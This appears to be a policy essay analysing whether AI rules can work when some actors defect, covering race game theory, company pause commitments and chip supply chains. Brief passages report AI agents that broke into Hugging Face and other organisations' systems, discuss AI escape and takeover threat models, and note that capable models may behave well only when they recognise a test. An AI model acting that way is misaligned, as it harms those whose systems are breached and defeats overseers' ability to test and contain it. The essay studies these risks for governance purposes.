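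Reducing the number of actors lowers the risk by a larger proportion when there are few of them. If each actor has a 1% chance of causing the harm, going from ten actors to five roughly halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, while going from 1,000 to 500 leaves it above 99%. This favours acting while few organisations can build frontier models, because once thousands can, a rule would have to stop nearly all of them.

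The risk of a breach also accumulates over time. If five actors each have a 1% chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach over ten years is about 40%, and it is higher if a sixth actor becomes capable.

The main weakness of the argument from numbers is that real actors differ in how likely they are to cause a breach, so it matters which actors a rule disables as well as how many. Suppose that 99 actors each have a 0.1% chance of a breach and one has a 50% chance. The total risk is about 55%. A rule that disables the 99 low-risk actors and misses the dangerous one lowers it only to 50%. Chip controls that stop universities and small companies but not a hostile state could have this result.

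Real actors also influence one another. Governments read the same intelligence and fear the same rivals, so they tend to break rules at the same times. If a hundred actors each have an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules in a decade, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If the decade is instead equally likely to be calm, with no breaches, or tense, with a 2% chance for each actor, the average chance per actor is still 1%, but the chance of at least one breach falls to 43%. If all hundred always acted together, the chance would be 1%, but all hundred would break the rules at once.

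Shared causes make the formula too pessimistic for a weakest-link harm, where the first breach does all the damage. For an aggregate harm, they leave the average number of breaches unchanged but make the worst case worse. Imitation differs from shared causes because one actor's breach causes the next. For example, a country might abandon a training limit because its rival did. Imitation does not make the first breach more likely, but it can turn one defection into a general collapse of the rules.

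### Which harms of AI one actor could cause

| Harm | Can one defector cause it alone? | What experts disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if the germ spreads well | How much AI helps people without laboratory skills |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | Yes, if nobody can contain the system | Whether it would happen, and whether others could contain it |
| Large cyberattacks | Some of them; most damage adds up target by target | Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
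| Lasting military lead | Yes | Whether a lead of months could become permanent |
| Job loss | Mostly no | How much and how soon |

An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a harm that one actor can cause alone. A germ that spreads from person to person needs no further help from its maker, so a second attacker would add little to the harm done by the first. But an attacker still has to obtain DNA, which suppliers can screen, and make the germ work in a laboratory. A non-compliant AI model may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Most attempts could fail, so reducing the number of attempts still helps.

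Loss of control is more contested. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI far more capable than humans would plausibly cause human extinction. It says this could happen even if the developer meant well, because training produces goals that nobody chose and nobody can directly inspect. If this is right, a single developer anywhere could cause the harm, so a halt would have to cover every country. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is alarming, but most respondents put the chance below 10%.

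Even people who expect AI systems to escape are unsure whether one escape would be a disaster for the world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did no catastrophic damage. Much depends on how far the escaped system is ahead of the systems that defenders can use against it. Defenders have a fair chance against a defector's model that is no better than a dozen others, but they may have none against one that is years ahead. A rule that holds back the compliers' models but not the defector's would worsen the defenders' chances, which is the best version of the perversity argument.

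Everyone may also misjudge the danger. If regulators approve a training run because they found nothing wrong in testing, and the system then escapes, the escape resembles Bostrom's physics accident more than a breach of the rules.

Most cyberattacks are aggregate harms. Gangs attack hospitals one at a time, so half as many gangs would do roughly half the damage. But millions of computers run the same operating systems, so a single piece of self-spreading malicious code could hit a large share of them at once. Such an attack, unlike a nuclear explosion, exploits a flaw that somebody can repair beforehand.

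In a military race the best effort decides the outcome, as with a best-shot good, except that one side wins and the others lose. A single defector can therefore take the lead, but it may not keep it. Only the United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. People who expect AI to be different usually point to the automation of AI research. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems that improve AI could produce vastly superhuman systems within months or a few years. A short lead might then grow instead of shrinking. If progress stays closer to its current pattern, rivals should catch up, though the defector might still gain a great deal by attacking while it was ahead.

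Job loss happens as thousands of employers replace workers, so a country that regulated most of its employers would prevent or slow most of it. But foreign companies that automate faster can undercut domestic ones, and one developer can supply software to all the employers. Armstrong suggests that if a large technology company automated a whole profession with a popular product, governments would probably not manage to ban it afterwards. They could still tax the product, retrain workers or support their incomes, even if the developer had broken the rules.

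The premise is therefore strongest for pandemics and for systems that nobody could contain, and weakest for job loss and ordinary cybercrime. A single law often covers several of these harms, so it can fail against one and work well against another.

### What partial compliance buys

Even where one breach is enough to cause the harm, its timing matters. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might take a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must be global, but a delay of two years could be very valuable if somebody used it to prepare.

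Suppose an AI model makes a certain kind of attack possible, the chance of such an attack is then 5% a year, and society needs three years to build a defence. Without rules, the world is exposed for three years, and the chance of an attack in that time is 14%. If rules delay the model by two years and work on the defence starts at once, the world is exposed for one year and the chance falls to 5%. Rules can therefore reduce the risk even if a defector eventually builds the model. But if nobody works on the defence until the model appears, the delay only postpones the three years of exposure.

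Bostrom also argues that even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, it is better for the protective ones to come first. A new technology tends to be hard to use at first, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those specialists gives some protection until the technology becomes easier to use.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the clearest attempt to use a delay in this way. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic gave the model to a handful of critical infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar.

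The head start that the project gave defenders was fragile. Within weeks, according to Just Security, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The delay also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, since no regulator could have required it. A developer with different priorities could have sold the same model to everyone or published its weights. A rule requiring developers to give defenders early access would at least secure the delay from those that comply.

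Researchers call such preparation societal adaptation to advanced AI. It means reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread, in addition to slowing the spread. It could include earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production to limit pandemics, and backups that let a hospital keep working through a cyberattack.

Some of these defences are best-shot goods, which makes them unusually robust against defectors. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the world, and one company can repair a browser that billions of people use. The drawback, which Hirshleifer identified, is that everyone is tempted to let somebody else pay. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* is optimistic about asteroid defence, an extreme case, because a single country would gain enough from deflecting an asteroid to pay for it alone. The threat from AI is less certain than an asteroid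 with a known date of impact, so governments may be slower to pay. A vaccine or software repair also has to reach people, and every hospital that does not install the repair remains open to attack.

### Harms without a defence

Defences may never catch up with some harms. Bostrom acknowledges that prioritising protective technology does not solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. An engineered germ might spread faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine, and its makers could keep designing new germs. Scher and colleagues argue that helping defenders early is not a sufficient answer to superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control such a system and there might be no second chance.

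In these cases, delay helps only if it gives people time to invent a solution or to build institutions that can keep the number of capable actors low indefinitely. Nuclear weapons may already be an example. Bostrom suggests that no technology may ever protect cities against them, and the world has relied on keeping them scarce and deterring the states that have them. That approach has worked since 1945, but it depends on materials that are still hard to make, whereas the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling.

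## Why companies and states would keep or break the rules

How likely an actor is to break a rule on frontier AI depends on what it expects to gain and what it thinks its rivals are doing. People who believe that someone will inevitably break the rules (premise 1) and that obeying them puts an actor at a disadvantage (premise 5) are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. It is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

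### Two games that differ in one number

Imagine two powers, A and B, have each promised not to train models above a certain size. Each can keep the promise or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps its promise | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B have each promised not to race. If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by keeping its own. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by keeping its promise. A therefore gains by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would still gain by racing even if it were certain that B would keep its promise. With these payoffs, restraint becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for racing is above 1. If inspectors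 would catch A one time in four, the penalty itself would have to be above 4.

Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner ends up with a system it can use. But a power that cuts corners to win may get a system it cannot control, or may provoke its rival into attacking first. Suppose these risks reduce the value of racing alone to 2.

| Assurance game | B keeps its promise | B races |
|---|---|---|
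| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races, but now does better to keep its promise if B does. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will show restraint. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A puts the chance that B will keep its promise at p, restraint gives A an average of 3p and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives 1 + 3p, which is better than 3p whatever the value of p.

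A has reason to comply only if it believes that an unsafe victory would be bad, that B agrees, and that B trusts A, because a B that feared A would race even though it would rather not. A government that considers the danger exaggerated still values an unsafe victory at 4, where others value it at 2, so the assurance game weakens premise 1 only for actors who fear such a victory.

Premise 5 holds in both tables, since a power that keeps its promise while the other races gets 0, the worst result. But it would have got only 1 by racing too, so it loses 1 point by wrongly trusting the other, even though in the first table it ends up 4 points behind the racer.

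### Whether victory would be worth having

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the people keenest on an American race to superintelligence should accept the second table. Those people assume that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower any other state, even a nuclear one. If so, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and it would have to improve so fast that they would have little time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold so much power at home that American democracy, which the race was usually meant to defend, might not survive.

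Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) Holding back is then the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. That follows if mutual restraint is so much better than every other outcome, but the 10 is an illustration, and with the milder numbers above a state needs even odds that the other will hold back.

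A government could understand the danger and race anyway. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers equally disastrous. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. An agreement that brought the Chinese chance below 10% would reverse the comparison, so a treaty has to make a rival's breach sufficiently unlikely, but not impossible.

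The argument has little force for someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary military and economic gains. That person would see victory as valuable and not especially dangerous, so the first table applies. Katzke and Futerman more or less concede this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they hope instead for an agreement limited to superintelligence.

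Another objection to racing is that it makes rivals more likely to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it, partly for this reason. In an assurance game, a government that announces a race lowers its rival's trust and so encourages the competition it feared.

### A leader and a laggard

The tables treat A and B as equals, though one side is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the gap between two states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how predictable the winner is. Each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to take full precautions. The paper measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of a safe victory, so a value of 2 means the harm is twice as large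 as the benefit.

The next table applies their formulas to a fairly predictable, winner-take-all race. "Clear leader" means a side that would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | Two equal rivals | A clear leader and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
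| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races, as critics of AI treaties predict, the leader knows that the laggard is racing. It pauses anyway because it still wins about 62% of the time and racing would add to the risk of catastrophe. If a government's fear of losing control grows, the laggard eventually stops as well.

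These results depend on the model's odd assumption that a state that pauses can still win. Its "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, under which nobody would win. The preprint also assumes that two states each decide only once. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint's evidence that governments are becoming more afraid consists of open letters, polls, summits and new institutes, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and includes the American executive order that Trump has since revoked.

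### More teams and better information

A developer can also take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

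A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The price is an added chance ε of disaster, which counts only if the team wins, so it comes to ε/n. The gain and the price balance at

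s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that is more than 1. Additional teams make the race more dangerous because each team is then less likely to win, and so worries less about the disaster that its own AI would cause.

With maximum enmity and µ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
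| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity brings the 60% down to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

Knowing how capable teams are usually raises the risk, because teams can then judge when cutting corners will help them win. A leader who sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, take moderate precautions. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams makes the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. And when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their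 own.

Inspectors can give A the assurance that the second table requires by reporting that B has trained nothing above the limit. But if they also report that B is two months behind, they supply the knowledge that makes the race more dangerous. An agreement would do better to have inspectors disclose whether each side is complying and keep its progress confidential.

The model contains no treaty, so it cannot predict whether anyone would obey one. Every team must race and can choose only how carefully. Nobody inspects or punishes the teams, and all of them feel the same enmity. Enmity is capped at 1, so no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts. It is mainly the direction of each effect that applies to real developers, above all that a careful developer has reason to become less careful as competitors join.

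### Playing more than once

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two sides can sustain restraint if they meet again. Suppose each side keeps its promise as long as the other does, and races permanently after a breach. With the numbers in the first table, a side that cheats gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

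That calculation assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. If the victim takes one extra round to notice, the cheater collects the gain twice, and the chance of another round must be at least 58% for restraint to remain the better choice. Faster detection therefore supports restraint even if the only punishment is an end to cooperation.

Repeated interaction encourages compliance only if the loser of one round can retaliate in the next. If the first developer of superintelligence gains a permanent lead, fear of retaliation cannot deter it from breaking the rules to get that lead. If leads last only months, a country that cheats this year has to deal next year with rivals who have caught up and no longer trust it. The answer to premise 1 therefore depends partly on premise 4, because the longer a lead would last, the more likely someone is to break the rules to gain it.

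When a developer chooses repeatedly between safe and unsafe work, the risk of its own accidents can also restrain it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game, lasting nine rounds on average, in which a company advances 1 step per round by working safely and 1.5 by working unsafely. Unsafe work brings a larger gain in every round, but each unsafe round adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. A patient company may therefore work safely without any rule. The game somewhat overstates this restraint because an accident harms only the company that caused it, while a real AI disaster could also harm others, which the company would ignore.

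### What companies have promised and done

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs, to let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

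The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less once a similar model is available without them. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. If every large developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards, as happens in an assurance game when players stop trusting each other to cooperate.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A self-interested company would behave roughly this way in the model by Roussel and colleagues, since a clear leader can hold back sooner than a developer in a close race. The promise is therefore weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when Armstrong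 and colleagues would expect developers to skimp most on safety.

Yet a few months later each company stopped some of its work without waiting for the other to agree. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

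The pauses came after the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer in that position has self-interested reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, worried customers and the chance that the next accident happens on its own network. The pauses show that companies will stop for some weeks when they expect to suffer from carrying on, but they are poor evidence that a company would stop for a year to prevent a harm that falls mostly on others.

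Anthropic's next step is better evidence, because no accident prompted it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as writing that no security incident caused the delay, and reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and security. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan American site Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's delay did not visibly slow Google, though six weeks is little time to change a release schedule.

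Other executives have said they would stop if everyone did. *Special Report*, an episode of Shapira's podcast on AI risk, plays a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answers "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined. Protesters then asked the other big companies to make the same promise. *Open Thread 424*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in March that Anthropic had expressed interest but that its new policy made no explicit commitment.

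These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, but a company can state them without giving anything up. One that secretly preferred to race could say the same, knowing that the condition would probably never be met. The psychologist Gary Marcus made this complaint in June 2026 in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, which accuses Anthropic of wanting credit for an option it did not plan to use. Delaying a training run partly answers his complaint, because the company gives up time. A contract to pause if named rivals also paused, with outsiders checking, would answer it better.

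Keeping the rules can also benefit a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which safe practices attract recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that applicants may praise the practice just to get the job. A less admirable benefit, which Brivael Le Pogam of the video company Argil raised in criticism of Amodei, is that regulation may protect incumbents, because large firms can afford lawyers and small ones cannot. Premise 5 is therefore not always true of a company that complies. But these benefits are most plausible for practices that require little of a company, and nobody has shown that either benefit would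 make up for losing a year.

### Whether one side should stop first

By autumn 2026, many people who worry about AI agreed that a pause by everyone would be good, but they disagreed about what a single company or country should do without such a pause.

Some hold that companies that take the danger of frontier AI seriously must stop developing it, whether or not they expect others to go on racing. Scott Alexander calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and criticises it in his essay *Against SURA*. Under his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, these companies' employees should also quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China continues.

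Alexander supports a global pause. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocked opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual, verified pause as if it were a plan to stop alone. His objection to SURA, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a global pause probably won't happen, and the outcome then depends on how careful the remaining developers are. If every careful company closes and every careful employee quits, the careless ones build the technology. On this view, SURA makes sense only if a race would almost certainly end in disaster whoever took part.

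Alexander is making the perversity argument, even though he favours restraint. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that people who resign loudly do change minds. He adds that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Alexander's case is more convincing when applied to a safety researcher, whose departure removes a precaution, than to an engineer whose work mainly makes the models more capable.

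The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered Alexander by arguing for conditional and limited pauses. A conditional pause depends on what rivals do, and a limited one covers only certain work or ends on a set date. Unlike an open-ended stop, both limit how much the side that pauses can lose. In the assurance game, a limited pause is a way to build trust. The side that stops first accepts a bad result for one round, hoping the other side will believe it in the next.

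Amodei is willing for Anthropic to take small steps alone but wants larger ones to be joint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. He wants limits on the pace of progress to be coordinated, first among companies in democracies and then between governments. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause, with a model that reaches a certain capability allowed to go further only if there is evidence of certain safety properties.

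In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. AI already does much of the work of improving AI, so the wait would slow AI development and give people time to study each model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

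The day after Part 2 appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes two milestones, AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to AI that does all AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
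|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low and calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain.

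The estimates help to gauge premise 5. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the American lead over China is usually no more than six to twelve months. A waiting period that caused a five-month delay would fit within that lead, though only narrowly if the lead is six months, so the United States could impose one alone and probably stay ahead. Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same delay to one of them could easily change which company leads. A company therefore has good reason to want the law to bind its competitors too.

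Lifland mainly objects that a few months is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing. His plan begins with one side stopping, but unlike SURA it covers what to do if the other side does not follow.

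### Evidence that would separate the positions

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. If it takes a year or two, an American slowdown, with some help from export controls, might provide much of that time, but if it takes ten years, no country's lead will be long enough.

Researchers could test this on successive models. They would correct a fault such as deception in one model, predict that the same method would prevent it in a much more capable one, and see whether it did. Repeated success would favour Amodei. If each generation brought new faults that the old methods missed, Lifland's longer estimate would look more plausible. Success would be harder to interpret than failure, because a capable model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

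Alexander and the supporters of SURA disagree about what happens after somebody stops. Useful evidence would include whether rivals match a pause, ignore it or hire the people who left, and whether public resignations lead to new laws. The pauses of August 2026 cannot settle this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each had recent accidents and might have stopped regardless of what the other did. Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. The case for going first will be stronger if Google or OpenAI adopts its own waiting period in the coming months without an accident or a law to prompt it.

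Nobody has tested how China would respond to an American pause. The United States could test this while giving up comparatively little if it paused for a few months, announced the end date, and said beforehand what it wanted in return, such as talks on inspections or a matching halt to a particular kind of training. If China didn't respond, that would be weak evidence of bad faith, since governments seldom settle such matters in a few months. If China agreed, its agreement would be more convincing if it included inspections, because a government that meant to cheat could readily agree to a halt that nobody could check.

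## Who could build frontier AI outside the rules

Premise 2 is that some government or company that has decided to break a limit on AI training also has the means to do it. Research ideas spread easily through papers, gossip and engineers who change jobs, but the best chips are harder to get because only a handful of companies can make them. Whether the premise is true therefore depends mainly on how many of those chips such an actor can get.

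### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip and putting it to work takes five main steps, and a few companies dominate each of them.

| Step | Leading companies | Where they are based | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei designs weaker but cheaper chips |
| Building the lithography machines that print its circuits | ASML | Netherlands | Can buy older machines but not the best |
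| Fabricating the chip | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC makes chips with older machines |
| Making its memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Cannot make enough |
| Running the data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Alibaba and Tencent are smaller |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary told ASML that the US government feared one had reached China anyway. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there. A single machine might help Chinese engineers understand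 the technique, but it could not make enough chips to supply an industry.

Memory is the other serious shortage. An AI chip needs a special kind of very fast memory beside the processor, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. For the rest, it relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

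Chip design holds China back less than chip production does. Epoch AI found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, released the same year, but also cost a third as much. A developer could in principle make up for weaker chips by buying three times as many, if Chinese factories could produce them. Those factories cannot yet come close to American output. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, though most of the chips counted as American are made in Taiwan.

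### Which states an agreement needs

An agreement needs to include every state that could build frontier AI by itself or supply a defector with the chips to do so. The United States and China can build it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control steps in the supply chain that a defector could not easily replace, and Japan makes materials and machinery that chip factories need. A defector that bought finished chips from Taiwan could start training within months, while one that bought EUV machines from the Netherlands would first need years to build factories around them.

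Other states can train a frontier model only with chips that one of these six has allowed them to get. An agreement could therefore work without Brazil or Kazakhstan signing it, as long as the suppliers attached conditions to the chips they sold there. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, are harder to leave out because they already have many chips and could rent them to a defector.

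China is the only likely defector that makes AI chips in quantity, so the other five can slow it down but cannot stop it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead their proposed agreement together. They expect that the two could bring in nearly every other country by offering security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, or by imposing sanctions if those offers failed.

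The closest thing to a coalition of suppliers excludes China. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). All nine partners participate in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. The signatories promised to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure and to set up five working groups. According to VOA (2026), they also agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

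The declaration aims to spread AI among friendly countries and keep it from rivals, so it does not restrain the signatories' own developers. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed on the day, though Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Washington expected the Dutch, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later. The Dutch had joined Pax Silica in June even as they lobbied against the Match Act, an American bill that would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China, a large market for the company.

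China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. The suppliers could also use their control over chips to enforce an agreement that China joined, but a coalition built to hold China back may make it less willing to join such an agreement.

### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. By Epoch's count, Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after an American model first did, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

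Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months using data on how long a task each model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models, so these figures largely describe the same developers. Epoch's seven-month estimate is longer partly because it averages over several years.

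The shorter estimates probably understate how far behind the followers are. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports his explanation that Chinese labs seem to "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put one of the best Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap.

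Release dates also understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to the lead to account for this.

A criminal group can download a finished model, so how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier matters more to it than China's ability to train models. But the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware to run. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about ten points below the top model on a general index, a bigger gap than the four-month lag suggests. A group without much money therefore has to use a model older or weaker than the best open-weight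 ones, unless it can rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model.

### Why the gap is not larger

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated China's lag from compute instead of test scores. Its reasoning, as ChinaTalk gives it, starts with the leading American labs having about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put China about 13 months behind. IFP thinks distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the lag Epoch observed.

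Capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so every doubling of the ratio adds about the same number of months. If a ratio of 16 gives 13 months, a ratio of R gives

lag = 13 × log R / log 16.

Each doubling then corresponds to 3.25 months of lag. Making up half the lag equals cutting the ratio from 16 to 4, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

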